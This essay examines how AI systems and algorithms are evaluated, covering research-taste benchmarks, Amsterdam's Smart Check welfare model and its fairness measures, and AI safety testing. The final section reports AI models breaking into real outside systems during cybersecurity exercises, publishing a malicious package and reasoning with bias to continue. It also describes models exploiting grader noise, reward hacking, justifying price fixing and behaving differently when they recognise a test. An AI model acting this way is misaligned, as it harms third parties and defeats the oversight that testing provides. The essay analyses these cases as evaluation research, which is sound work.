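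Epoch could measure how well each method trained a model, and the agents knew what they were supposed to improve, so these failures didn't come from the lack of a grader. The agents had trouble finding a method that worked, and when they couldn't, they exploited the noise in the measure.

SDPO is a demanding standard, however, because people publish the methods that work. Epoch was comparing two AI attempts with one success from a large number of human attempts. A human team with the same brief and 3,000 hours might well have failed too. The test also covered only one technique, and both companies have since released stronger models. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but it had probably seen the paper in training and seems to have worked partly from memory. Fable 5.1 probably knew the paper too, but it tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

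### Grading the choice of question

Jaffe and Sherburn count picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but they don't measure it. Other researchers have tried, but each attempt has had to use a proxy for a problem's real value.

One substitute is expert opinion. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two research proposals they preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only the judgements they felt strongly about. Estimated human agreement on the final 92 pairs is 77%. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 60%, but with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so its score is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

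A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the model had enough time for a considered opinion. More time might improve the experts' agreement, but it wouldn't show that they were right, because a proposal that every expert likes can still produce nothing useful. To find out which of two proposals was better, somebody would have to carry out both.

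Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, judge research proposals by what researchers did next instead of asking for opinions. Six models used the literature up to 2025 to write more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compared with papers the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but did much worse on the concrete approaches. This method is inexpensive and works on a large scale, but it rewards a model for predicting its field, so a proposal better than anything people tried in 2026 would get a low score.

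Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report nearly the opposite result in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. The scoring probably explains part of the conflict, because *IdeaTaste* would penalise an excellent study design that differs from the study researchers actually ran. An engineer training a model on research taste would have to choose between these benchmarks, and might get quite different models from each.

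### Writing the evaluation for a fly laboratory

Even when the question is fixed, turning a piece of science into an evaluation can take a lot of scientific work. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this with fruit fly experiments in which scientists use light to control selected neurons, film the flies, and look for changes in behaviour. The analysis has seven steps, from tracking each fly on video to testing whether the light affected how long its feet stayed on the ground.

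Horstmann and colleagues describe revisions to the instructions for six of the seven steps, and often to the grader as well, even though scientists had already published methods for this analysis. The table gives some examples.

| Step | Problem | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the flies' paths on a common scale | The instructions required an order that only helped the grader | The grader accepts any order |
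| Locating 21 points on each fly's body | The instructions set no standard, and the agents' work was too inaccurate to use | The instructions give the error measure and a target |
| Calculating speeds | A video of n frames gives n − 1 speeds, and agents filled the gap differently | The instructions give the length of the output |
| Finding when each foot leaves the ground | The instructions described the scientist's own method, which kept agents from trying others | The instructions describe only the problem |
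| Testing for an effect | The instructions didn't say what counts as one sample | The instructions define a sample |

Some of the errors were in the scientists' own work. When agents kept failing on certain experiments, Horstmann and colleagues investigated and found that the reference answer had flipped coordinates. They also found mistakes in the definitions of some movement measures, which had survived several rounds of peer review. In the statistical analysis, the reference solution left out some of the flies' steps, but nobody had told the agents to do this, so the grader would have marked them down for not guessing it.

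Deciding what counts as one sample is a scientific decision, because it can change whether an effect is statistically significant. Deciding how accurately the analysis must locate a fly's foot is also a scientific decision. Horstmann and colleagues made many such decisions for the agents, and corrected part of the original research, before the evaluation was fair. This fits the claim that building the evaluation is the main difficulty, but only because building it had come to include so much of the research. The effort is worthwhile for an analysis that a laboratory will run on thousands of videos, but makes much less sense for a study that will be done once.

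The agents did best when they could see a score. For the body points, they had labelled examples and an error measure, and in all 11 attempts with more than one version, the last version was better than the first. For tracking the flies, Horstmann and colleagues didn't give the agents the measure for grading the results, and all 12 attempts failed. They compared successive versions for eight of these attempts, and in four the agent submitted something worse than its first version. The agents often looked at images of their results, but failed to notice obvious errors or explained them away.

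The missing score was probably not the only cause, since following several flies that keep crossing paths is a hard visual problem. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and newer models may do better. But scientists who build tracking software also start without a score. They watch the video, notice what goes wrong, and invent ways to measure it.

### Reed's argument that practice needs the real world

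If evaluation is part of research, AI systems would have to work out how to evaluate success in a new field to master it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that they couldn't work this out from inside a data centre. Reed disputes the widespread belief that once AI can do AI research, it will soon become better than people at everything.

1. AI systems get good at what they practise. One supplier of training environments describes an engineer spending a week on each, to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed doubts that skills built this way carry over to much else.
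2. AI companies lack the data for practising most tasks. The internet contains actual code, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.
3. Learning more from each example wouldn't help, because for most tasks there are no relevant examples to learn from.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap. AI researchers in a data centre couldn't tell whether a simulated exercise had improved the real skill, much as passing tests did not show that METR's maintainers would accept a patch. And some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until people in a market respond to an offer.
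5. AI will therefore become superhuman in most fields only after companies have used it widely in those fields.

Without such use, Reed expects AI systems to improve their scores on benchmarks while their abilities outside the laboratory lag behind.

Reed and Foody both think AI most needs a reliable signal of success. Foody thinks experts can write down much of that signal, while Reed thinks it has to come from customers, voters and opponents.

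The most obvious reply is that skills may generalise, and a model trained on code and mathematics may also improve at work it has never practised. Reed says that if reinforcement learning did this well, AI companies would have shown it by now. TasteVal, published five months later, offers some evidence against Reed's first premise. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training their models specifically to design experiments. If so, the improvement is a by-product of general progress, and models have overtaken experts at a task the models had hardly practised.

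That is only a possibility, though, and AI research is a favourable case. Models get a lot of practice at closely related work such as coding, and AI experiments produce numerical results within hours. As with computer-checked proofs, the feedback comes from inside the data centre. Reed is willing to suppose that AI will automate AI research but doubts that this will help it run a large company, and TasteVal can't settle whether it would.

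The tasks with the hidden scoring rule are a better test of the fourth premise. If models couldn't judge their own progress without an official score, they should have done terribly. Instead they kept roughly half of their compute multiplier, partly by building substitutes for the score. But Opus 5.0 could find public datasets similar to the hidden one. In one of Reed's examples, a designer must decide which of several drones would help Ukraine's war effort most, and no public dataset exists for that.

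Reed's point about markets is sound, but it shows only that AI needs some contact with the people concerned, not how much. Reed describes preparing for weeks for Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game, and finding the plans useless almost as soon as real opponents start to play. A very able player would probably be surprised in the first game too, but might have adapted by the third. After a few real games, the player has some relevant data, and the ability to learn a lot from each example becomes extremely valuable. Reed answers that nobody could develop such an efficient learner without a diverse set of real problems to test it on. This is the least convincing step in the argument, because games, proofs, software and laboratory data are already quite diverse, and a system that learned all of them quickly would have a good chance of learning to run a business quickly too.

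Some of Reed's other examples don't depend on markets. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would need trials in patients, which would take years however clever the researchers were. Such cases support the conclusion that AI can't master everything from a data centre. But the missing signal comes from biology, and a few well-run trials would provide it without companies having to use AI throughout the economy.

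This dispute affects forecasts of AI progress. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will far surpass people. The estimated probability that better research taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes, among other things, that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, are improving just as fast, which Hall and Myers's results give some reason to doubt.

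### When experiments are slow

A researcher can also know exactly how to judge a result and still have no quick way to get it. A biologist with forty untested hypotheses may know which experiment would test each one but lack the laboratory time, money or patients. A better scoring rule wouldn't provide these, so building a grader isn't her main difficulty. AI could still help her by predicting which experiments are likely to fail. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of experiments from TasteVal, the models' errors were already halfway between those of a crude guess and the minimum that random variation allows. But each of those experiments had to fit within 40 hours on one chip, and the models could see the scores of earlier experiments from the same run. The biologist's experiments may take a year each, and she still has to decide which of the forty is worth running.

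## Welfare fraud in Amsterdam: when people disagree about what counts as success

The people involved in a project to improve welfare checks in Amsterdam couldn't agree on what a good result would look like. In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate. It ended the project in November 2023, after a live pilot. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by journalists from MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave them several versions of the model and ran their tests on data that it could not legally share.

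### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass a suspicious application to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people who are overpaid may have to return the money.

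Officials also had good reason to worry about discrimination. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check used an "explainable boosting machine", a model that lets staff see how each piece of information affects a score. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as details such as postcodes that can reveal someone's ethnicity. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated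 it, and a third decided on the benefit, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms.

The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that city employees had assigned in past cases. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city admitted the label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of some group, the model could learn to flag that group too often, and a test that used the same labels would score those flags as correct.

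### Four measures of fairness

The city planned to test whether the model treated different groups equally, but equal treatment can be defined in many ways. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the city's original model, where "innocent" applicants are those whose applications did not warrant investigation.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged applicants, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
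| False discovery rate | Innocent applicants, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Innocent applicants flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Innocent applicants flagged, as a share of all innocent applicants | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the four measures. An innocent non-Dutch applicant was 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent Dutch one. But a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, so Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth measure, the false discovery rate.

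The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on efficiency. The choice is reasonable, but the false positive share has a serious weakness. If 90% of the applications in some group contained errors, the model could flag every innocent person in that group and still have a false positive share of only 10%. Someone who cares most about how the city treats innocent people would probably prefer the false positive rate.

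### Why the measures conflict

The disagreement between these measures is partly a matter of arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relevant identity while studying COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It relates four quantities within a group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of people who are true cases, such as applicants with serious errors.
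- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are true cases.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of true cases the tool misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate or false-alarm rate, is the share of everyone else whom the tool flags.

The identity is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

To see why it holds, suppose that in each of two groups of 3,000 applicants, 60% of the applicants a tool flags are true cases, and the tool misses 30% of all true cases. The groups differ only in their share of true cases, which is 20% in Group A and 10% in Group B.

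| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 600 | 300 |
| True cases the tool finds (70%) | 420 | 210 |
| People it flags, if 60% are true cases | 700 | 350 |
| Innocent people it flags | 280 | 140 |
| All innocent people | 2,400 | 2,700 |
| **False-alarm rate** | **11.7%** | **5.2%** |

An innocent person in Group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in the other group. The city's preferred measure also differs, at 9.3% in Group A and 4.7% in the other group. The designers could lower Group A's false-alarm rate to 5.2% while keeping 60% of flags correct, but the tool would then miss 69% of the true cases in Group A. They could instead reach 5.2% while still missing 30% of true cases in both groups, but 77% of flags in Group A would have to be correct, so a flag would be more likely to be correct in Group A than in the other group.

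The dispute over COMPAS followed this pattern. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were right. 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, so Chouldechova's identity meant that a tool with equally accurate ratings had to have unequal error rates.

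The shares in the first table imply a similar difference in Amsterdam, with about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in that data counted as investigation-worthy. With base rates this far apart, no realistic model could have satisfied every measure.

The identity applies to caseworkers as much as to algorithms, so replacing Smart Check with people doesn't avoid the conflict. The conflict doesn't arise when the base rates are equal or when the tool never flags an innocent person. The identity also doesn't determine how large the conflict is, and a small difference in base rates may cause one that nobody minds. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, because the identity only rules out closing all of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it compares it to whack-a-mole and writes that reducing bias by one definition will always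 increase it by another.

It also doesn't show which measure is right, or whether the base rates are accurate. If caseworkers were quicker to label a non-Dutch applicant investigation-worthy, some of the difference between 47% and 60% would come from their bias. The arithmetic would still hold for the labels, but equalising error rates based on those labels wouldn't guarantee equal treatment of people who had done nothing wrong. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

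### Correcting the model

When the city tested the first version in May 2022, it found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

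The team then reweighted the training data. Among past applications with serious errors, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for applications without such errors. This weakened the link the model could learn between errors and anything associated with a migration background.

The correction worked on the city's chosen measure, since Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the false discovery rate had grown substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and this gap had also widened. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

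Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned about this kind of problem. A model could treat migrants fairly on average but still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Checking every combination is impractical. Five characteristics with two values each, such as man or woman and parent or non-parent, produce 32 groups. The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, or about 50 per group, and only a few in each group would be wrongly flagged.

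Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who wrote a report on fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, makes a related criticism in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. Designers often tell an algorithm to perform as well as possible while selecting equal numbers of men and women. Weerts says there are "a billion ways to achieve that", many of which have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality. These methods can measure a difference between groups but can't determine whether the difference is justified.

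### The live pilot

The city ran the corrected model on real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. In Lighthouse Reports' analysis, Smart Check led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It also had new biases, as it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

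The city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam, its research website, is more favourable. It says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports gives more detail and based its analysis on figures the city supplied, so its account is probably the better guide. But the model replaced the caseworkers' initial check during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two directly.

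"Inconclusive" may well be a fair description of the bias results. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same relative gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

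The training data explains some of the excess investigations. More than half of its cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population. A model trained on so many suspicious cases will tend to give ordinary applicants high scores. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed this, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

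Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to refine it. But in November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the city council that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been "very difficult to justify". The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

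Caseworkers took over the initial check again, although the city's own test had found them biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision", because the city had gone back to a process with the same kind of flaw. If the city wouldn't accept this bias in a model, it should at least have measured it regularly in its staff. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has repeatedly postponed it.

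### An objection that better scores would not have met

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had opposed Smart Check well before the pilot. City staff first presented the project to the council in autumn 2021. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to using age as a risk factor and to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

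The city responded to the complaint about age by dropping that variable and some others, which openresearch.amsterdam presents as a success for public participation. But the rest of the advice was about whether the city should profile applicants at all. Even if Smart Check had equalised all four fairness measures, the council could still have objected that the city was examining thousands of people's records to catch a few, and that equal numbers of needless investigations for every group were too many.

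De Koning thought the council would never have approved the project because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. He may be right that nothing would have persuaded them, but their fear was reasonable about a year after the government resigned over the last scandal. Their view also seems common among people in their position. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions, with Smart Check as an example. A hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly and didn't change their basic opposition.

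Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said it had always considered the existing system discriminatory as well. She and other advocates thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They were more concerned that benefits had not kept up with the cost of living, that recipients had to document every change in their lives, and that officials distrusted them. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

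### Wicked problems

Half a century earlier, Rittel and Webber (1973), two professors at Berkeley, described this kind of dispute in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*. They argued that scientific methods suit "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves, but that most public policy problems are "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil. They listed ten properties of wicked problems, four of which bear directly on the evaluation framing.

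A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because how people describe it depends on what they think should be done about it. For the designers of Smart Check, the problem was that the city investigated the wrong applicants. For van der Vliet, it was that the city distrusted people who needed help. In de Zwart's question, it was that people missed out on money they were owed. Each description needs a different evaluation, and a model could do very well on the first evaluation without helping at all with the other two problems.

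The problem also has no stopping rule. A mathematician can stop when Lean verifies her proof, but planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, or decide that the result is good enough. De Koning's team wanted another year, and could have made an equally good case for one more after that. Groot Wassink ended the project because he didn't think he could defend it politically, not because the model had reached an agreed score.

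A solution also has no final test, because its effects continue for years. The city counted wrongful flags over a few months, but it would have needed much longer to learn whether Smart Check kept people out of debt, or whether fear of an algorithm discouraged people from applying for benefits they were entitled to.

Finally, every attempt has consequences. Rittel and Webber's example was a motorway, which nobody can build as a test and then easily remove. Smart Check's pilot could lead to real investigations of people who needed the money soon, and the city could not undo a home visit. Karpathy's condition that a new attempt can start from scratch is therefore not met here, and neither is Wei's requirement that everyone agree on which solutions are good.

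These properties fit Amsterdam well, but the theory can be taken too far. Rittel and Webber wrote that responses to social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false". Yet if Lighthouse Reports is right about the pilot, Smart Check failed by almost anyone's standards, since it led to more people being investigated without getting better at finding errors. The city could also test the model without consequences for applicants. Before the pilot, staff discovered the first model's bias by rechecking applications it had flagged. Ordinary evaluation was useful for the prediction task inside the project, which was fairly tame.

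### Asking people before choosing the measures

An evaluation can also be valuable when people disagree about what counts as success, because it makes the disagreement explicit. Unlike a caseworker who distrusts an application, the designers of Smart Check had to say which errors they considered worse, so critics could examine that choice and calculate how much it harmed other groups. The city discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it needed something to compare the model with.

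Two proposals from 2026 go further by collecting the views of the people concerned before choosing a measure. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes starting with interviews, workshops and documents to find out what matters to those who will use a system, be accountable for it or be affected by it. A team then turns their concerns into constructs, or defined things to measure, and identifies evidence for each. In the paper's hypothetical example, a rail company is considering an AI tool that ranks job applicants. Staff worry that the tool might create extra work and that colleagues might trust its rankings too readily. The team turns these worries into questions about productivity and over-reliance. It also records what remains uncertain and which questions it can answer only by watching the tool in use.

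The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, wants to gather that sort of evidence on a large scale. According to *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026), thousands of panelists will use commercial AI systems in realistic tasks and report what they did, including when they ignored the AI, worked around it or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions will run through the same scenarios so that researchers can compare ideal use with ordinary use. FRAME will then publish indicators, such as how much rework a tool causes and which groups have to make extra effort to get the same result. Schwartz and Waters call AI deployments wicked problems and present the indicators as descriptions, not as new targets for optimisation.

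Both methods could have improved Smart Check. The city didn't consult the Participation Council until about two years after design work began, when it had already made the basic decision to predict suspicious applications. In earlier interviews, people would probably have mentioned the parents whom the city's bias test overlooked. FRAME's approach might have shown how staff respond to a flag, but its panelists work on safe substitute tasks, so someone playing a welfare applicant doesn't risk losing the money they need for rent.

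It is much less clear that either method would have resolved the main dispute. In the rail example, the question of who benefits and who takes on new risks becomes the construct "fairness and equity". In Amsterdam, the argument started with that label, because it could describe any of the four measures in the first table. Holmes and colleagues want constructs to be neutral and unambiguous, but choosing between those measures means deciding whose burden matters more. The council's advice to stop the project can't become a construct, because it is about whether to go ahead. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried their method in a real deployment, and that an organisation's politics may limit what people can agree on or even put on record.

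Amsterdam asked the people affected and then overruled them. Better interviews wouldn't have changed the city's power to do this. In 2024, the city dissolved the Participation Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

In a democracy, elected council members can settle disagreements like this one by voting on whether the city may profile applicants, which kind of error is worse, how large a gap between groups is tolerable, and what result would end the experiment. The losers may still think the decision is wrong, but the city then has a legitimate standard for judging a model. In this limited sense, even Smart Check's success could in principle be scored. The case gives much less support to the framing's stronger claim, that building the grader is the main difficulty. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, and felt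 that the council was "being informed" instead of being asked to vote. She thought the city still had to decide what bias is and when profiling is justified. Once it had decided, calculating the scores would have been easy, because every fairness measure the city considered is a simple fraction based on the same four counts of right and wrong flags.

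## AI safety: showing that a system will not do serious harm

Almost everyone agrees that an AI system shouldn't break into strangers' computers or help someone make a biological weapon. The people who argued over Smart Check wanted different things from it, but AI developers and their critics would mostly judge these acts the same way. Safety is still hard to evaluate because developers need to show that a system will almost never do these things, including in situations nobody has tested.

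### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model goes through 1,000 trials and does nothing harmful. If it fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. For 1,000 trials the bound is about 0.3%, and for any large number of trials it is roughly 3/n. If people use the model a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a day.

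| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 a day |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the trials can't show this. Thirty failures a day might be acceptable if they are only rude replies, but even one a year is too many if it gives real help with a biological weapon. Running large numbers of trials is also impractical when each one is long. If each trial takes an agent ten hours, three million trials take 30 million hours of running time.

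Even these bounds depend on generous assumptions. If the 1,000 trials consist of 50 scenarios run 20 times each, and every run of a scenario has the same result, the developer effectively has 50 trials and the bound rises to 5.8%. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the original bound doubles to 0.6%. The trials also have to be a fair sample of what the model will encounter in use, including people trying hard to make it misbehave.

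### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products.

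Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model tested whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded it was a replica, and stopped its attack when it realised the mistake. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

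After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other case as severe, so the rate was about one incident per 120 million transcripts.

That figure is very weak evidence of how the models behave when they have the opportunity to do harm, because in most of the transcripts they never had one. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise like the one Mythos 5 had faced, with no solution inside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went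 beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations.

The figures of one in 120 million and 80% can both be correct. To predict how much harm a model will do, developers have to know how it behaves in a dangerous situation and how often that situation will arise. That frequency depends on users, other companies and mistakes like the open connection, so developers cannot determine it by testing the model alone.

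Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that misbehaviour this serious was possible. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of being real with signs of being simulated. It had described milder versions of the same behaviour in some of its system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. In a business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 had described price fixing as unethical and then justified doing it.

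Grading the incidents was also difficult, although nobody thought the break-ins were acceptable. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company also wrote a letter to Congress saying that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than "misaligned goals" did, and later walked the letter back.

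By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points after editing the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had no task to finish, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as a combination of recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

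This reassessment took weeks of work on a handful of transcripts. An automatic grader could have recorded that a model had entered a real system, but the developer also needs to know why. Whether the model made an honest mistake or was willing to do harm affects what the developer should fix and how worried it should be about other situations.

### When a model recognises a test

AI models can often tell when a situation is artificial, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Evaluators may therefore see only how a model behaves when it recognizes this, much as a driving examiner sees only how people drive with an examiner in the car. Fable 5.2, for example, recognized that the simulated vending business was artificial.

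If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does, only about 100 of 1,000 clean trials provide evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use. The upper bound on its failure rate there then rises from 0.3% to about 3%. If it recognises every test, no number of clean trials provides evidence about ordinary use. Evaluators usually don't know how many tests a model recognises, because it can recognise one without mentioning it.

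METR (2026) raised this problem in a March review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the company was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment tests, which look for unwanted goals or behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

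The results can be hard to interpret. In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Better training may have made the newer models safer, or they may have been better at noticing that they were being watched. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about which explanation is right.

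Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Every time Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 took a harmful action in the simulation, it had first stated that the environment was simulated. Both models were right, so they might not have done the same to a real company. But Mythos 5 had also stated that it was in a simulation, and its victims were real. A model that behaves well only when it is sure its actions have real effects is dangerous if it is too easily persuaded that they don't.

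A new test of biased reasoning, which Anthropic kept out of training, gives better evidence that training helped. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of biased reasoning of any Anthropic production model. Adding more training environments designed to teach good behaviour also reduced the rate on the same test.

The hard part is keeping such a test separate from training. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the models to game them.

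### Why checking can be harder than producing

Wei's law relies on tasks that are easier to check than to do. Researchers disagree about how far people can rely on this when AI systems are much more capable than the people checking their work.

Sceptics often cite the halting problem as a case where producing a good example is easy but checking is impossible in general. Almost any programmer can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

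Optimists answer that nobody has to check every possible program. If a programmer submits one whose behaviour is unclear, the checker can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Similarly, many websites accept visitors' comments only in a simple formatting language, because ordinary web code may hide something harmful and is much harder to make safe.

A checker can also require the producer to supply supporting evidence. Anyone with a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers, but someone who sees only the result may be unable, in practice, to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the check takes moments. Lean likewise requires the author to supply the proof.

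These answers work well when the producer is honest or the property has a short proof. They are weaker against an adversary, who will look for work that seems obviously fine but isn't, and who needs only one input that the checker gets wrong. Training that rewards a high score can also produce work that fools the grader, even if nobody intends harm, as the reward hacking by coding agents showed.

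The two sides are partly talking about different claims. An expert can usually confirm quickly that a program has a security hole on line 40, because that claim is about one example, but the claim that the program has no security holes is about every possible input. A developer who claims that a model will not do serious harm is also making a claim about every possible input, and unlike someone with a Lean proof, she has no short derivation to hand over.

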